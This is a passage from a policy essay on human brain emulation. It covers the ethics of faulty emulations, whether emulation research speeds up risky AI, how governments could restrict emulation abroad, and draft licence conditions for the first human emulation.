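Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The forum analysis supports this. By one forecast, the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for some 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. But advising governments to hurry isn't much use, because emulation is held up by a lack of brain data, and a government can't get that data sooner just by deciding to.

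### Faulty animals and faulty people

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. Under this principle, emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica, *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*). A laboratory would therefore need as good a reason to pinch an emulated rat's tail as to pinch a real one.

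No animal-research law seems to require this. The European directive covers live animals, so a laboratory could do things to an emulated monkey that would be criminal with a real one. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests adapting the "Three Rs" of animal research, under which scientists replace animals where they can, use fewer of them, and reduce their suffering. Emulation makes reducing suffering easier in one respect, because programmers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. But pain shapes what animals learn, so a mouse emulation without it would be weaker evidence that the method works.

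The exception for countervailing evidence also has a problem. Asked what would count, Sandberg told Ars Technica that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest the simulation was "not close at all". But a damaged emulation that was suffering would also have abnormal activity. Sandberg saw some of this difficulty, saying that something like an epileptic seizure probably meant no consciousness but was getting closer to something worrying. A regulator shouldn't let a laboratory drop protections for an emulation just because it works badly.

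The same problem is more serious with human emulations. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". He said researchers might have no right to switch them off, and he was unsure whether they could store one and try to make a better version. In a 2013 talk covered in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he said an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes. The article also quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compared building conscious software to engineering disabled infants for research and said these minds would have no representative on any ethics committee.

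*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company, OpenMind, that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is about to try emulating a human. The company expects to fix faults by trial and error, adjusting the connectome and other settings while it runs the safety tests that AI regulations require. If the early versions are conscious, every adjustment would be an experiment on a conscious subject. A donor can consent to the scan, but 500 faulty versions would be 500 subjects who had not consented.

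*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. This seems right, because a technician, however kind, can't protect an emulation from an employer's bankruptcy.

### Would emulation research make AI more dangerous?

Some critics think emulation research does net harm, although they would welcome a finished emulation. Their reasoning goes like this:

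1. Nobody will go from no emulation to a complete human in one step. Researchers will first get accurate models of single neurons, small circuits and the rules of learning.
2. If these partial results are good enough to matter for emulation, they will also be useful to AI developers.
3. AI companies are better equipped to exploit them, and a project large enough to emulate a brain could not keep its findings secret.
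4. The research therefore speeds up dangerous AI until it succeeds completely, and it is more likely to stall partway.

They add that using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model will make it more capable without making it more human. Some of these critics worry much less about wiring maps, because a map doesn't show how the brain learns.

The opposing hope is that emulations could help make AI safe. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reasons for expecting this, including that people already understand how other people think and that an emulation should inherit human motives. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of a country with a four-year lead. If its emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, they get 4,000 years to work on safety before anyone catches up.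 Salamon was least sure whether emulation could come first, since better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. Participants at a 2011 workshop put the chance of brain-inspired AI arriving first at 85%. They leaned, by a very narrow margin, towards thinking that faster progress on emulation would increase the risk from AI.

Specialists have continued to disagree. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarised a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI-safety work, doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI. He said little could have helped horses compete with cars. Sandberg and Randal Koene, who ran the workshop, thought emulation research might not advance AI much, because a team can copy low-level processes without understanding the algorithms those processes carry out.

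The forum analysis makes both the fear and the hope look less important. Its author expects AI that matches people at most mental work within 20 years and probably within five to ten, whereas human emulation would otherwise arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Even after such AI exists, three slow physical stages would remain:

| Stage | Time needed with advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
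| Scan and test at least one mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months |

These take 7 to 20 months in sequence if nothing goes badly wrong. The analysis also estimates that emulations would run at most about five times faster than humans, which reduces Salamon's 4,000 years to 20. Each would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or $175 million to $700 million a year, compared with the $40,000 a year assumed earlier for Hanson's firm. AI would therefore undercut them even more easily.

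The feared harm is small too, since the analysis estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. All these figures are rough, but AI risk would be a strong reason to ban or rush emulation research only if they were wrong by a very large factor. The main exception would be if the world agreed to pause AI development, because emulation might then have time to catch up. Governments negotiating such a pause would need to say whether it covers emulation.

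The estimates also affect how much time legislators can expect to have. If advanced AI arrives in the 2030s, a human scan could follow within a few years, which is less time than Britain took to legalise mitochondrial replacement.

### What an objecting government can reach

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for computer systems that can have experiences (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). But governments have tried to stop their citizens from doing other things abroad, and most of the available tools have a precedent.

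| Tool | Step it reaches | Precedent | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecute citizens for what they do abroad | Death and fixation | In 2024 Italy extended its surrogacy ban to Italians who use surrogates abroad | Hire foreigners |
| Discipline clinicians | Death and fixation | The General Medical Council struck off a British doctor, Michael Irwin, in 2005 over a plan to help a friend die on the Isle of Man | Use staff licensed only in the host country |
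| Restrict exports of brains and scans | Storage and scanning | American rules of 2025 restrict bulk transfers of biological samples and data to six countries, including China | Die abroad, or carry the data out on disks |
| Restrict computing | Running the emulation | The United States has limited exports of AI chips since 2022 | Smuggle or rent chips, or wait for better ones |
| Refuse to recognise the emulation | Use | France long refused to register the parentage of children born to surrogates abroad | Act through a company |
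| Attach conditions to funding | Research and scanning | EU research grants can't pay for work abroad that every member state forbids | Use private money |
| Declare a moratorium | Any step, but most usefully running | Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 | Ignore it, or wait for it to expire |
| Sign a treaty | Any step, among members | The UN failed to agree a treaty on human cloning and adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005 | Move to a country that hasn't joined |

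Prosecution would work best against someone who fixes a living donor. English courts can already try a British citizen for a murder committed abroad, so a British surgeon could not avoid the charge by flying to a permissive zone. Prosecution would be harder after a lawful assisted death, because the government would have to punish something that was legal where it happened, using witnesses who live there. Prosecutors in England have almost never charged relatives who accompany someone to die in Switzerland. They would probably be more willing to charge a company's executives, who profit from the death and may live within their jurisdiction. A medical regulator can end a doctor's career with less evidence than a criminal trial needs, but the people who section and image a brain don't need a medical licence.

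Governments would need to rewrite export rules to cover brain scans. The American rules on biological data apply to genomic data only when a transfer covers more than 100 people, and a scan used for emulation comes from one person. They also cover only listed kinds of data, such as genomes and proteins, and connectomes are not on the list. A rule written for brain scans would close both gaps, but it couldn't stop someone who chose to die and be scanned in the permissive country.

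Controls on computing look more promising for the first emulations. At $25,000 each, the chips for one emulation would cost between $250 million and $1 billion, and few suppliers could fill the order. A government that controls chip exports could ask what the chips are for. These controls would weaken as chips improved, and a firm could also avoid them by renting computing time in a third country, as Chinese AI companies have done.

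Refusing to recognise an emulation made abroad would punish the emulation rather than its operator. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against France in 2014 because its refusal of recognition harmed the children, who had not chosen how they were born. An emulation would not have chosen how it was made either. Treating it as software would also strengthen the operator's claim to own it. A government would do better to refuse to enforce the operator's ownership and to stop the operator from selling the emulation's work in its country.

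Conditions on funding affect universities more than they affect rich donors. After the American government limited funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, California's voters replaced some of it with $3 billion in state money in 2004.

The 67 people Caviola and Saad surveyed were divided on a moratorium, but leaned slightly towards thinking it would be good to create no digital minds until 2040. Supporters wanted time to prepare. Opponents feared that a moratorium would delay safety measures too, and that the stakes would be higher by the time it ended. The survey probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important. For human emulation, 2040 is a poor end date, because the ban might expire just before emulation became possible. Governments could instead forbid anyone to run a human emulation until the same method had passed agreed tests on animals.

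A treaty would apply that rule in several countries at once. In the 2015 conversation, Eckersley said that landmine treaties had probably worked about as well as a good treaty could, though many countries never joined. In 2025, five European members of the main landmine treaty announced that they were leaving, which shows that support can fade quickly when governments feel threatened. An emulation treaty might not need many members, however. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, to produce most digital minds in the first decade. An agreement between the countries that make the chips and microscopes would be more effective than a declaration signed by all the others.

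### Silence, a ban or a licence

A permissive jurisdiction has its own reasons to care about how it regulates emulation. If it sets no rules, it saves money and may attract firms that no other jurisdiction would approve, but it has no inspectors and no power to help an emulation in distress. The firms also risk a hurried ban after the first scandal, so the lack of rules suits a firm that wants to move fast and doesn't expect to stay.

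A ban is clear and cheap, and it makes sense for a small country with no regulator able to judge a brain model, but it will not stop a firm that can move its frozen brains elsewhere. Legislators should decide in advance what happens if someone breaks the ban. An emulation that already exists would need protection, and the police should not be able to delete it as illegal software.

A licence is the best choice for a country with independent courts and enough scientists to check an application. Britain's experience with mitochondrial replacement suggests that licensing would be slow, and Hanson's tax on emulations could help to pay for it. The main danger is a rival country offering the same licence with fewer conditions. Objecting governments can make the laxer licence less attractive by promising to recognise emulations from countries that meet an agreed standard and to let those emulations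 sell their work, so that a firm would lose customers by choosing the laxer country.

### Conditions for the first human emulation

A licence for the first human emulation could start from a draft like this:

1. The applicant has used the same method to emulate at least two mice and one monkey, and an outside laboratory has tested them for memories that the living animals had learned. The applicant publishes all failures.
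2. The donor died lawfully and left recorded consent to both the scan and the running program.
3. The emulation has a guardian whom neither the operator nor the donor's heirs can appoint, pay or dismiss.
4. The emulation, the guardian and the regulator can each order a pause. Only a court can order deletion.
5. Only one copy runs at a time, and the operator keeps no more than two sealed backups.
6. The computers have no internet connection, and an outside team has tried to break into them.
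7. The operator has paid in advance for storage and for 1,000 hours of running time.

The evidence from animals could come from just a few of them. Suppose an outside laboratory teaches each of two mice five left-or-right choices, picked at random, and keeps the answers secret. The chance that their emulations would get all ten right by guessing is 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰). Scanning two mice would cost $60 million to $200 million, according to the forecasts given earlier. The emulated mice should also have to learn something new and remember it the next day, which a model with fixed connections could not do. Even emulating a monkey can't show whether language or a sense of self would survive emulation, so the first human emulation would still be an experiment.

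*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that the choice of the first person to emulate is especially important, because the emulation will have that person's character and will influence how the public sees all other emulations. A regulator could reasonably ask for a psychological assessment of the donor from before their death. The article's claim that emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence is much less convincing, since a copy of one brain starts with only that person's abilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that governments consider banning simulations of living people without their consent. Since the dead can't object, the draft extends this proposal to them.

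The power to pause partly answers Sandberg's question about faulty emulations, because a paused emulation feels nothing and the operator can restart it later with a better model. But pausing is so cheap that any operator short of money would be tempted to pause the emulation and never restart it. At the forum analysis's cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 2 petabytes costs about $40,000 a month, roughly the same as one hour of running time. The licence should therefore require the guardian's approval for any pause longer than about 30 days, unless the emulation asked for it. Because of the 1,000 prepaid hours, worth $20 million to $80 million, the operator could not cite a lack of money.

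The guardian needs a channel to the emulation that the operator can neither read nor edit. American transplant hospitals must give living donors an independent advocate for a similar reason. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that digital minds should be able to state their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that they want to leave their situation. These are good minimum standards, but an emulation with a damaged language system might be unable to do any of these things, so the guardian would also need access to its brain activity and to doctors who could interpret it. Gizmodo's list of proposed rights also includes full access to one's own source code and the right to copy oneself. Both would be unwise for the first emulation, which could use them to evade the limit on copies or to damage itself before anyone understood how it worked.

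Limiting the emulation to one running copy deals with Eckersley's worry about power through copying, and it keeps a mistake from affecting thousands of minds. It also postpones the question, raised in *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's article, of what it means to "kill" one version while others keep running. But a grant or the donor's own fortune, not investors, would have to pay for the first emulation. A later licence could allow more copies if the emulation agreed to them after some months of ordinary life.

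A regulator also needs a way to enforce the limit if the operator tries to leave the country. For armed drones, Eckersley discussed shutdown codes that require several key-holders to act together. The same arrangement could protect an emulation's backups. The operator, the guardian, the regulator, a court and a foreign regulator could each hold one of five keys, with any three needed to open a backup. The operator could still smuggle the disks abroad but could not read them without help from two other key-holders. A running emulation would be harder to protect because its data has to be readable, so inspectors would need to be in the building whenever it was awake.
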